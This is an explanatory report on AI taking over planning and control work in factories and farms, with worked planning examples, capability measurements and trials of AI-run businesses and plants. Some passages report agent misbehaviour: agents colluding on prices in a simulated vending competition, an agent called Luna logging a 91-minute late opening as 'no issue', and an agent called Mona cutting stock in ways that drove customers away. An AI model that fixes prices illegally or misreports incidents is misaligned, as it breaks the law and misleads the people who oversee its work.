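# AI in place of human labour in industry and agriculture: planning, substitution, dependence and safety

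## How factories and farms are run, and which decisions people make

For more than two centuries, farm and factory owners have used machines to do parts of the work that people once did. The most recent of these machines is artificial intelligence (AI), software that recognises, judges or plans where a person used to. It steers tractors and adjusts chemical reactors, and researchers and vendors are extending it to decisions about what to produce next month or next year. How much this matters depends on which decisions people still make.

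Economists who study automation divide production into tasks. A task is a unit of work, such as steering a tractor or setting a reactor's temperature, that a person or a machine can do. Labour is the work people do, for a wage or on their own land. Capital is the lasting equipment, buildings and software a producer uses. Most jobs combine many tasks, so a machine can take over one and leave the rest to the worker. A driver whose tractor steers itself still refuels it, clears blockages and judges whether the ground is too wet to drive on.

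### Four layers of decision

A chemical plant may have thousands of measurements and control loops, according to Skogestad (2017) in *Economic plantwide control*. That is too many to reconsider every time the price of a raw material changes, so engineers split the decisions by time scale, from corrections that take seconds to schedules that cover weeks. Brunaud and Grossmann (2017), in *Perspectives in multilevel decision-making in the process industry*, extend the division to decisions made in the company's offices. Their schedules cover two days to four weeks, their production plans six months to a couple of years, and their investment models ten years. The planning horizon is the length of time over which a planner counts the consequences of what it does now. Companies draw the boundaries between layers in different places, but four layers cover most of the decisions in both factories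 and farms.

| Layer | Time scale | In a chemical plant | On a grain farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process control | Seconds to minutes | Hold the reactor at its set temperature | Keep the tractor on its line and the seeder at its rate |
| Scheduling | Hours to days, sometimes weeks | Pick the next product to run, and for how long | Pick the field to harvest tomorrow |
| Production planning | Weeks to a season, or longer in large firms | Set each month's output of each product | Choose a crop and a fertiliser rate for each field |
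| Investment | Years | Build, convert or close a production line | Buy land, a combine harvester or a grain store |

### A chemical plant

In a plant that makes several grades of one chemical, the bottom layer of control is a process controller, the device or program that keeps a machine at its set values. Every few seconds it reads the reactor's temperature, compares it with the set value and opens or closes a coolant valve. No person takes part in these routine corrections. Operators in a control room watch the readings, change set values and step in when something breaks.

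Many plants add a more elaborate program on top, which works over minutes. *Integration of chemical process operation with energy and systems infrastructure*, by Flores-Cerrillo and Swartz, describes this "model predictive control", in which the program uses a model of the plant to calculate a series of future settings, applies only the first, then measures the result and calculates again. Another program may shift the set values, perhaps once an hour, towards the cheapest way of running the plant. An article in Control Global (2011) lists the limits this search must respect, including minimum and maximum flows, pressures, temperatures and compositions, and safety and environmental constraints. Engineers choose the objective (the quantity to minimise or maximise, in this case cost) and specify the limits. The machine then runs the bottom layer within those limits, largely without human intervention.

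A scheduler at the plant chooses how much of each grade to make, when, and in what order. She works from the month's targets, the levels in the storage tanks, the open orders and the state of the equipment. Changing grades takes time and usually produces some off-specification material, which favours long runs, but customers want small amounts of many grades and tank space is limited. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *The Impact of Control Technology* (2014), a schedule must also work when supplies and prices of energy and raw materials are uncertain and demand varies over time. A scheduling model for a batch plant with ten tasks, five vessels and 48 hourly slots already has 2,400 yes-or-no choices, and Brunaud and Grossmann note that the time a computer needs to solve such a model grows exponentially with its size.

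In Brunaud and Grossmann's example, each plant's monthly targets come from two levels of planning. A global planner allocates every product in a family of chemicals to production areas, and an area planner divides that allocation among the plants. Each plant's scheduler then works out how to meet its targets. Planners work with monthly totals in tonnes. If a warehouse starts May with 400 tonnes, receives 900 and ships 1,000, it starts June with 300, and the planner has to judge whether that will last through a maintenance stop. According to the textbook section *The Control and Optimization Hierarchy*, long-term corporate plans are based on projections of demand, the availability of raw materials and past operating costs. Firms revise these plans weekly, monthly or quarterly, often with linear programming, a method that finds the best plan when costs and limits rise in proportion to the quantities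 involved.

Senior managers and the board decide on investments, typically once a year, and a bad enough decision can put the company out of business. One model in Brunaud and Grossmann's review covers several chemical sites over ten years. Each site has a fixed number of slots, each for a reactor and the equipment that follows it. The model determines when to fill a slot, at what size and for which family of products, and whether to close or convert existing equipment. It requires a demand forecast for each of the ten years, and the forecasts become less reliable for later years.

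Targets are meant to pass down through the layers and information about what is achievable to pass back up, but Brunaud and Grossmann report that companies run each planning process separately and exchange little information between them. If each layer optimises only its own part and hands the result down, the layer below may have no workable way to carry it out, let alone a good one. People then correct the plan by talking to each other. The scheduler rings the planner to say that the May target is impossible, for example, and the planner tries another. Brunaud and Grossmann compare one mathematical remedy to a manager and staff repeating this kind of exchange until they agree, and note that real organisations manage only a few rounds. A computer can complete hundreds, which is a large part of the commercial case for letting it plan.

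Flores-Cerrillo and Swartz consider it clearly impractical to replace the whole hierarchy with a single predictive controller, though they grant that it is possible in principle. They argue that the time scales are too far apart, the problem is too large and complex, and reliability would be a worry. They leave open how much to delegate to such a controller. The people who remain oversee more than they used to. Flores-Cerrillo works for the industrial gas company Linde, and the paper describes a modern set-up in which one person can monitor and remotely control several plants through software platforms shared across the enterprise.

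Human planners also use knowledge that isn't in the data. In an example that Brunaud and Grossmann take from the research literature, a company may keep selling a customer an unprofitable product because that customer also buys very valuable ones. A program that picks products by their individual profit would drop the unprofitable one, unless someone who knew about the customer had included the connection in the model.

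### A grain farm

On a family farm that grows wheat and maize on a few hundred hectares in a rich country, the farmer makes most of the decisions in all four layers. The farmer may hire a driver at harvest, pay an agronomist for advice and answer to a bank, but the farm has no global planner and no separate scheduler.

Second by second, the driver or a satellite-guided steering system keeps the tractor on its line, and a metering device drops seed at the set rate. During harvest, the combine operator slows down where the crop is thick and watches for grain leaving the back with the straw. Each day the farmer decides what to do next and where, based on the weather forecast, a walk through the field, a moisture reading from a handful of grain and a rough idea of which machine is free. Harvesting wheat that is slightly too damp means paying to dry it, but the same wheat may be worth much less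 if it is left through three days of rain.

Before each season, the farmer chooses a crop, variety and fertiliser for every field, using soil tests, what grew there last year, seed and fertiliser prices, and the price a merchant will contract to pay for grain not yet grown. Longer-term decisions include whether to rent the neighbour's land, replace the combine, or build a grain store so as to sell in winter instead of at harvest. These depend partly on interest rates, land prices and whether any of the farmer's children want to take over the farm.

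Farms and chemical plants differ most in how soon people discover a mistake. A chemical planner sees last month's results and can change this month's plan. A farmer who picks the wrong variety may find out only at harvest, cannot correct the choice until the next planting, and even then may not know whether the variety or the weather was at fault. Someone who farms for forty years gets about forty tries, which makes learning hard for people and just as hard for any machine that has to learn by trial and error in a real field.

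### Mechanisation, automation and AI

Three kinds of machine have entered these layers. Mechanisation replaces muscle. A tractor pulls what horses and people used to pull, and a pump moves what workers once carried, but somebody still has to steer the tractor and switch on the pump. Conventional automation repeats a fixed routine, like the controller on the coolant valve or a factory arm that welds the same seam on every car body. It needs no attention as long as conditions match what its designers assumed, but if a car body arrives ten centimetres out of place, the arm welds in the wrong place.

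AI takes over perception, judgement or planning. A camera system that tells weeds from maize seedlings has to recognise new plants in changing light, and no engineer could write a complete set of rules for that. In planning, the line between AI and conventional automation is blurred. Planners have used linear programming to draw up production plans for decades. It doesn't learn, and whether to call it AI is partly a matter of taste. Which task the software takes over matters more for workers than what its makers call it.

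Most current AI rests on machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules. For example, engineers show a program thousands of labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical reward, such as the profit from a simulated week of production. Flores-Cerrillo and Swartz cite work that applied it to scheduling a chemical plant. A language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Developers turn it into an AI agent by connecting it to other software and giving it a goal, so that it can read a stock report, compare suppliers' prices and draft an order with little further instruction. A robot is a machine that moves or handles physical things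 under the direction of a program, which may follow a fixed routine or use AI.

American patents suggest that inventors apply AI in agriculture more to decisions than to physical work. *Sensing, Thinking, Doing* (Onel, Brito and colleagues, 2025) sorts patents from 2003 to 2023 by the human ability that each invention imitates. Of the AI content in farm patents, 68.2 percent concerned reasoning and learning, 20.7 percent perception, and 11.1 percent physical execution, which includes the robot pickers and driverless machines that get most of the attention. "Planning and control" alone made up 44.28 percent, but this category combines planning with the control of machines, so it does not isolate decisions about a season or a decade. Patents also do not show who adopts an invention, and the researchers counted as AI the fifth of farm patents that scored highest on a statistical measure, a cut-off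 that they chose themselves.

### How many people work in the two sectors

Agriculture, forestry and fishing employed 916 million people in 2023, or 26.1 percent of all workers, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Employment indicators 2000–2023 (July 2025 update)* (2025), which draws on data from the International Labour Organization (ILO). Industry employs roughly another quarter. Factory workers are only part of that quarter, because industry also includes mining, construction and public utilities under the ILO definition reproduced in Our World in Data's *Industry jobs as a share of total employment*.

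Farming's share of employment varies widely between regions and countries. In FAO's figures for 2023, it was 46 percent in Africa and 5 percent in Europe. FAO's *The State of Food and Agriculture 2022* gives 72 percent for Uganda, 76 for Malawi and 86 for Burundi, which leaves at most about one Burundian worker in seven for industry and services combined. In rich countries, 3 percent of workers farm and three-quarters work in services, according to Voronoi's *Services is the Top Employment Sector*, a graphic based on World Bank data. That leaves a little over a fifth for industry. World Bank's *As incomes rise, farm employment drops* shows that within countries, too, the poorest 40 percent of the population are more likely to farm than everyone else.

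These estimates are rough in places. Where a country surveys only established businesses, the count leaves out the self-employed and unpaid family workers, and Our World in Data repeats the warning that this severely understates farming's share. Most people who farm do not work for a wage. FAO puts the number of waged workers who depend on farm jobs at 300 to 500 million, perhaps half of the sector's workforce at most. Hired pickers can lose their jobs to machines, but smallholders have no employer to dismiss them. Automation affects smallholders, if at all, through the price their crops fetch in competition with larger, better-equipped farms.

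Employment shares are also a poor measure of how many people rely on the output. In a rich country where 3 percent of workers farm, few people would lose their jobs if machines took over the remaining farm work, but the whole population depends on farming for food. In Malawi, automation could affect the livelihoods of most of the workforce.

The worry about AI in production links planning, substitution, dependence and safety through three claims. The first is that better planning makes substitution profitable. Substitution means that a machine does a task a person did before, so the same output needs less labour, and an expensive machine earns back its price only if a person or program keeps it busy with the right work for years. The second is that substitution creates dependence, because a producer who no longer employs drivers or schedulers has nobody to call on when the system stops. The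 third is that dependence makes a failure or a misdirected system more harmful. A fault that used to delay work for an afternoon could ruin a harvest, and a program that pursues the wrong objective is harder to switch off once no one else can do its work. Any of these claims may fail to hold in a given case. For example, a farmer who buys a driverless tractor but keeps the old one, and has a daughter who can drive it, has replaced labour without depending much on the replacement.

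## How a machine plans production over months and years

Before a program can plan a farm's crops or a factory's output, someone has to describe the decision in terms the program can compute. The state describes the farm or factory at a given moment, including what grew in each field last year, how many tonnes the warehouse holds, and how many hours each machine has run. Actions are the choices open in each period, such as which crop to sow or how much of each product to make. Constraints, such as a tank's capacity or a permit's limit on water use, rule out some of those choices. A model predicts the state that each action leads to. The objective is usually profit over the whole planning horizon.

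Profit that arrives later normally counts for less, since money in hand can earn interest and the future may turn out differently. The discount factor, written γ (the Greek letter gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much less. With a yearly γ of 0.95, a profit of 100 counts as 95 if it arrives a year later, about 60 after ten years and about 21 after thirty. The program then searches for the actions that maximise

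J = p₁ + γp₂ + γ²p₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹pₙ + γⁿV(s)

Here p₁ is the profit of the first period, n is the number of periods in the planning horizon, and V(s) is the value of s, the state in which the plan leaves the farm or plant. The formula needs this last term because full stores, fertile soil and a well-kept combine are still worth something to whoever runs the farm after the plan ends. Omitting the term treats them as worthless. When weather and prices are uncertain, the program usually maximises the average of J over many possible futures.

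### Methods for finding the plan

A small example shows how linear programming finds a plan. Suppose a plant makes two grades of a chemical. Grade A earns 70 a tonne and takes two hours in the reactor, while grade B earns 40 and takes one hour. This month the plant has 160 reactor hours and enough raw material for 100 tonnes in total. If it makes only B, it earns 4,000. If it makes only A, it runs out of hours at 80 tonnes and earns 5,600. The best plan is 60 tonnes of A and 40 of B, which uses up both the hours and the raw material and earns 5,800.

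On a graph with tonnes of A along one axis and tonnes of B along the other, each limit is a straight line, and together the lines enclose the workable plans. Because each tonne of a product adds a fixed amount of profit, a best plan always lies at a corner of this area. One common solving method moves from corner to corner for as long as profit goes up, and it works the same way with thousands of products and limits, which are too many to graph. The solution also shows how much profit would rise if a limit were loosened. One more reactor hour would let the plant make 61 tonnes of A and 39 of B, for 30 more in profit, while one more tonne of raw material would add only 10. Economists call these figures shadow prices, and a manager can use them to decide whether overtime is worth paying for.

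To plan a year, the planner repeats the quantities for every month and links the months through the stock carried over from one to the next. The program then empties the warehouse in the last month, because stock left over after December earns nothing in the formula. Planners prevent this by requiring a minimum closing stock or by giving the leftover stock a price, which is equivalent to the V(s) term.

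Model predictive control, which many plants already use to plan minutes ahead, also works for planning months ahead. The program carries out only the first month of its plan and then replans from the stocks it measures. If a June delivery fails to arrive, July's plan starts from the actual stock. The end of the plan also moves forward by a month each time, so the program never carries out the final month, in which the plan would leave the warehouse empty.

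Both methods need a model written in equations simple enough to solve. Reinforcement learning can do without such equations, but it needs many trials. The program tries an action, receives a reward and a new state, and adjusts its estimates of how much reward each action eventually brings. Since a real field allows only one trial a year, the training takes place in a simulator that can run through thousands of seasons in a day. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state and needs hardly any calculation in use. Errors and omissions in the simulator carry over into the policy. If the simulated farm has no slugs, for example, the policy will include no precautions against them.

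In all three methods, a person has to set up the problem, but a language-model agent can take over part of that work. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) lists formulating and solving optimisation problems among the things AI agents can now do. Such an agent might read the month's orders, emails and maintenance log, write the limits and the objective as code, pass them to a linear-programming solver, and place orders according to the result. The solver does the arithmetic, at which language models are unreliable. Errors in the set-up are more dangerous, because the solver will correctly solve the wrong problem. For example, an agent working from the accounts alone would drop an unprofitable product, even if the sales team's emails show that its buyer also buys very valuable ones.

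### A crop rotation in numbers

An invented example shows how much the horizon and the end state matter. A field can grow maize or soy. Maize earns 500 per hectare after soy and 420 after maize, while soy earns 400 after either crop. The last crop before the four-year plan was soy. For simplicity, γ is 1, so later profits count in full.

| Plan | Crops in years 1 to 4 | Profit over four years | Profit plus value of end state |
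|---|---|---|---|
| One year at a time | Maize, maize, maize, maize | 1,760 | 1,760 |
| Strict alternation | Maize, soy, maize, soy | 1,800 | 1,880 |
| Best four-year profit | Maize, soy, maize, maize | 1,820 | 1,820 |

A planner with a one-year horizon grows maize every year, because maize earns 500 in the first year and 420 in each later year, while soy would earn 400. Each choice maximizes that year's earnings, but together they produce the lowest total in the table. A planner with a four-year horizon grows soy in the second year, which earns 20 less than maize would that year but raises the next maize crop's earnings by 80.

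The four-year planner still grows maize in both of the last two years, because its plan leaves out year five, when maize sown on that field will earn 420 instead of 500. If the planner assigns a final value of 80 to a field left after soy and zero to one left after maize, alternating the crops totals 1,880, compared with 1,820 for ending on two years of maize.

The end value of 80 is too high for a farmer who would sow soy when the soil is depleted. If two fields alternate endlessly between soy and maize, one starting after soy and the other after maize, the first is 100 ahead after one year, level after two, 100 ahead after three, and so on, so it is worth about 50 more on average. The error does no harm here, because an end value only needs to be accurate enough to produce the right decision. Alternation trails the best four-year plan by only 20, so any end value above 20 leads to the right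 rotation.

Replanning every year solves the problem without an end value, even with a horizon of only two years. After soy, the best two-year plan is maize followed by maize, worth 920, so the farmer sows the first maize crop. A year later, the best plan is soy followed by maize, worth 900, compared with 840 for two more years of maize. The farmer therefore sows soy instead of the second maize crop, and the rotation continues.

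Reinforcement learning finds the same rotation but takes more steps. Early in training, planting soy after maize looks worse than planting maize again, because soy's immediate reward is 400 and maize's is 420. Once the program has tried soy and recorded the reward of 500 that follows, its estimate for soy (with γ at 0.95) rises to 400 + 0.95 × 500, or 875. The estimate for a second and third year of maize is 420 + 0.95 × 420, or 819.

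Discounting hardly affects the plan for this field, since the loss from repeated maize appears within a year. In an endless plan, alternation remains best for any yearly γ above 0.25. But replanning every year with a five-year horizon never accounts for damage that takes thirty years to appear, and a longer plan with γ at 0.95 counts only about a fifth of it.

### What the objective leaves out

The planner also runs down anything else that the objective or the horizon leaves out. If groundwater has no price in the objective and no limit among the constraints, the program will schedule pumping until another cubic metre no longer adds enough yield to cover the cost of the electricity. If the objective covers this year's output but not next year's repairs, the plan will run machines hard and put off maintenance. Workers' skills are perhaps the easiest thing to lose this way. Each schedule that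 software draws up saves a scheduler some time, but the accounts don't record that she is getting out of practice. People also plan like this, and farmers were emptying wells long before computers existed. But a program that searches thoroughly will find savings that a person would have missed, including savings that deplete something nobody counted.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), some pastries went unsold in the summer, and Mona stopped ordering pastries and fresh food. The only food left was a chocolate ball in plastic wrapping, which keeps well at room temperature. This eliminated the waste, but revenue kept falling, and a barista described groups of customers who came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left, saying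 they would never come back. The story rests largely on his account. If it is right, Mona cut the easily counted cost of spoiled pastries but lost sales, which were much harder to count.

Objectives can also leave out the law. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which three agents ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Price agreements between competitors are illegal in most countries, but a bank balance does not reflect that until someone imposes a fine.

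Anyone who notices such an omission can correct it. In the crop example, the correction is a single number, or a rule that maize may never follow maize, which costs 20 over the four years. In a linear program, the shadow price of a limit on water shows what that limit costs the farm in profit. Machine planning may have an advantage because people can inspect a written objective but not a manager's habits. This answers the objection wherever people know what is missing and can measure it. They have to detect a change in the missing factor before the damage becomes hard to undo, know roughly how each action affects that factor, and value it accurately enough to choose the right action.

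Last year's crop in a field passes all of these tests, because the farmer knows it for certain and its effect shows at the next harvest. Machine wear does fairly well, because running hours and vibration are easy to record and a new bearing has a price. Soil organic matter does much worse, because it changes slowly and varies so much across a single field that several years of samples may not reveal a decline. The water level in a well is easy to read, but it also depends on rain and on how much the neighbours pump. A farmer who prices groundwater correctly and leaves it in the ground may be leaving it for the neighbours to pump, so a shared limit works better than a price in one farm's objective. A company can find out how much skill its workers retain only by having them do the job without the software, which reduces output.

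Researchers have looked for a more general safeguard that penalises an AI system for any large change to its surroundings, so that nobody has to list the omissions in advance. Osogami notes that these measures apply only in relatively simple environments, such as grid worlds (small simulated worlds made of squares), because they depend on observing the state of the environment. No sensor lets a farmer observe the state of the soil in that way.

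### How well AI agents sustain long plans

Running a business for a year takes more than solving a planning problem once, because someone has to remember earlier decisions, notice when conditions change and negotiate with suppliers who want higher prices. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025) said that the leading models lagged furthest behind people in planning, especially on longer tasks. He also said that AI would need longer-term planning to replace people in some jobs, and that companies had a huge commercial incentive to develop it.

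Bengio relied on measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50 percent time horizon. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI agents, and fitted a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster after 2024.

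An AI agent's time horizon measures how hard a task it can complete, which is different from its planning horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the measure does not show how long an agent can work alone. It also does not mean that the agent has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

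*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November, with much longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information. The models did much worse on the update's tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review.

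Statisticians and critics have questioned how much the rising curve of AI time horizons means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models that progressed through the 2-to-30-minute range gained less ability than the chart suggests. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost in step with each doubling of task length, so the finding casts less doubt on recent progress.

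Data from real work lower the estimates much further. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for research tasks inside the company. Agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring model training to 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

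In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used such data to estimate how long a task an agent can complete with an 80 percent success rate. He estimates about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure is approximate because it includes Naam's adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap of that size. An 80 percent success rate is also more relevant to a factory manager than a lower one, though even 80 percent would be poor for a production schedule.

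### Businesses run by AI agents

Tests in which an agent runs a business come closer to production planning, because early mistakes affect later results. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and moves stock from a storeroom to the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, deliveries arrive late and unhappy customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

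GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and find products at good prices. So the leading agents can now run a simple simulated business at a profit for a year, but they earn far less than the roughly $63,000 that the company estimates a good strategy would make. The scoring also has the same flaw as the four-year crop plan. Under the instructions, only the agent's bank balance at the end of the year counts, which sets V(s) to zero, so the best way to finish is to stop buying and sell off the stock.

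Agents have done worse with real businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents made all the business decisions, and people restocked the machines for a fee. In Project Vend, a collaboration with Andon Labs, the AI developer Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the first phase made no profit, because mistakes accumulated and customers talked the agent into discounts. Results improved in the second phase, but Anthropic and Andon Labs had introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles at once, so nobody can tell which helped. Futurism reports that one agent ran a kiosk at a newspaper's offices while another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles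 of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

The longest of these trials in a full-sized shop began in San Francisco in April 2026, when Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to open a store and make a profit. Luna chooses the goods, sets prices, keeps the books and schedules the staff. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that a little over $60,000 remained after about five months, with revenue of around $20,000 and a bill of about the same size for using the AI model. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

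These figures imply total spending of just under $60,000. Rent is $7,500 a month, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Five months' rent plus the AI bill would come to $57,500, leaving almost nothing for wages and stock, so the published balance probably omits some costs. But many new shops with human managers also lose money in their first months, and the trial has no human-run shop for comparison.

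Luna's handling of employee lateness is better evidence of how it manages long plans than the balance is. The agent wrote an attendance policy after the store opened and then lost track of it. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna did not look up the stored policy until months later, when staff at Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for existing policies. A person who had forgotten the rule might have come across it by chance or heard about it from a colleague. After the search, Luna recommended dismissing the worker, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out. In July another employee opened the store 91 minutes late, and Luna logged the incident as "no issue".

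In Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up their own businesses and run them with real customers. Eight of those listed had each made between zero and four sales and lost between $18 and $503. That is too few sales to judge a business by, but the results fit the pattern of the other trials, in which the agents do better in simulation than with real customers. None of these systems resembles what Cohen and colleagues call a long-term planning agent, whose incentives worry them because it would plan over long horizons far better than people can.

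### Why a growing season is different

In principle, a system that can do a week's work should be able to manage a growing season. METR's time horizons are measured in hours of human work, and a farmer may need only two or three days at a desk to plan a season. Most of the work that follows consists of short, largely unrelated jobs, and METR notes that a thousand one-hour problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task. The length of a season in months is therefore a poor measure of how difficult it is to manage.

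Machines have difficulty learning to plan over months and years because results come back slowly. According to Newsroom America's report, reinforcement learning brought large gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers automatically, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A test can show within seconds whether code works, whereas a sowing decision can't be judged until harvest, and even then the weather makes its effect hard to isolate. Crop simulators can supply quick answers for training, but they include only the soil and weather effects that someone has modelled.

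Farm work also differs from METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear instructions and criteria for success. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. It also compares agents with a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. That is a weak standard on a farm, where much of the value of experience comes from knowing which corner of a field stays wet or which contractor turns up on time. An agent can learn such things only if somebody has written them down or installed a sensor.

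Mistakes on a farm are also harder to undo than mistakes in software. METR gives each agent six separate runs at every task, and a programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, but a farmer who sows the wrong variety has missed that spring's chance to sow the right one. Small error rates also add up over a season. If a season depends on 26 weekly decisions, an agent that gets each one right 99 percent of the time has a 77 percent chance of making no errors, and at 95 percent the chance drops to 26 percent. Many errors do little harm, and a farmer or a yearly replan can correct some of them, but a late sowing or a missed disease will still affect the harvest. Planners are easier to train and test in chemical plants and heated greenhouses, because sensors there report within minutes and one batch or crop soon follows another.

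## What AI has done in factories and process plants

Engineers have let AI run parts of several working plants, mostly in process control. One of the longest-running cases is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by boiling point, extracts butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR ran the plant until April 2022, when it sold the business that became ENEOS Materials.

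### Two valves in Yokkaichi

*"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study by Yokogawa, the control-systems company that supplied the AI, explains why the column was hard to run. Two valves keep the liquid at the right level and control how much waste heat and steam the column receives. If the level drifts, quality suffers, and unnecessary steam costs money. Weather changes upset the balance. Conventional controllers could not manage this, so operators adjusted both valves by hand.

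Engineers trained a reinforcement-learning program on a simulator they had built from the plant's design data. They checked its choices against past records and live readings, and for a time operators typed in the valve settings it proposed. After that, they connected it to the valves. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the program controlled the column for 35 days without a break in January and February 2022, that the product met its standards, and that people only had to monitor. The project took a year and a half to reach the end of that test.

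The program resumed control of the column after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials jointly announced that the program had by then controlled the column for almost a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C, and that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it (Yokogawa, 2023). They reported that it used 40 percent less steam than manual control.

A footnote limits that figure to the steam that operators previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the plant as a whole saved a smaller share. The companies give no tonnages and describe no trial that alternated between the program and the operators under similar conditions, so repairs or a change in the plant's workload could explain part of the saving. They also measured the saving against manual control, which does not show how the program would compare with a better conventional controller, if one could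 be built.

Yokogawa's accounts also differ slightly on how well the program copes with change. According to the 2023 announcement, the same control model could stay in use after the shutdown, even though engineers had modified the plant. According to the case study, Yokogawa revised the program using data from the plant, and the new, more stable version started in April 2022. Perhaps the old version would have coped and the engineers improved it anyway, but in that case it was the revised version that ran stably for a year.

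### The people who still work there

In a 35-day test at a chemical plant, an AI program controlled two valves on one column. Yokogawa's 2022 announcement described this as AI autonomously running a chemical plant, which suggests a plant without people. But operators still watch the column and can stop the program and return to the ordinary control system. During the test, several of them phoned a colleague to ask whether to stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of.

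The program took over a tiring task, but people still do most of the work of running the plant. Engineers supply the plant data, and people design the reward, plan what to do if the program malfunctions, and carry out maintenance and repairs. The current version keeps the liquid within 5 percent of its target level. Engineers are working on a new version, and the team wants to get that figure down to about 2 percent. The team would also like to use the program in the next stage of production, polymerisation, but expects that to be difficult.

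Yokogawa (2025) has since announced a larger application, in which several coordinated programs of the same type directly control acid gas removal at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia that belongs to the energy company Aramco. This process uses a liquid called amine to strip unwanted gases from natural gas, and steam to clean the amine for reuse. Cook (2025), in a trade magazine, reports that the plant uses 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less power. OGN's *Aramco, Yokogawa deploy AI agents at gas plant* describes these as early results and adds that Yokogawa introduced the programs in phases. Fadhili suggests that the method can work beyond a single column, but the reported savings are all Yokogawa's own claims.

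### A fairer comparison, in cooling plants

The best-designed trials took place in buildings, whose cooling plants resemble those that many factories use. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a program on a chiller plant that cools several buildings on a university campus and on another that serves a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The researchers worked for Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind, and Trane, the company that supplied the existing controllers.

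Every five minutes, the program read 50 measurements and compared up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as which machines to run and how cold to make the water. It discarded those it predicted would break a limit and, from the rest, usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. No person had to approve the choice, but the building's own system checked it for safety and could change it.

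The researchers compared the program with Trane's rule-based controller by alternating them daily for three months. They excluded the first two hours after each handover, so that one controller's decisions would not affect the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The program used about 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the commercial building, and kept within the comfort limits about as well as Trane's controller.

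These savings are more credible than Yokogawa's, because both controllers ran under much the same conditions and Trane's had been tuned before the trial. They are still the developers' own results, and the researchers fixed software faults during the trial. The program also saved less in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment runs close to capacity and the program has fewer options. A building that needs most of its cooling in such weather might save less over a year than the trial suggests.

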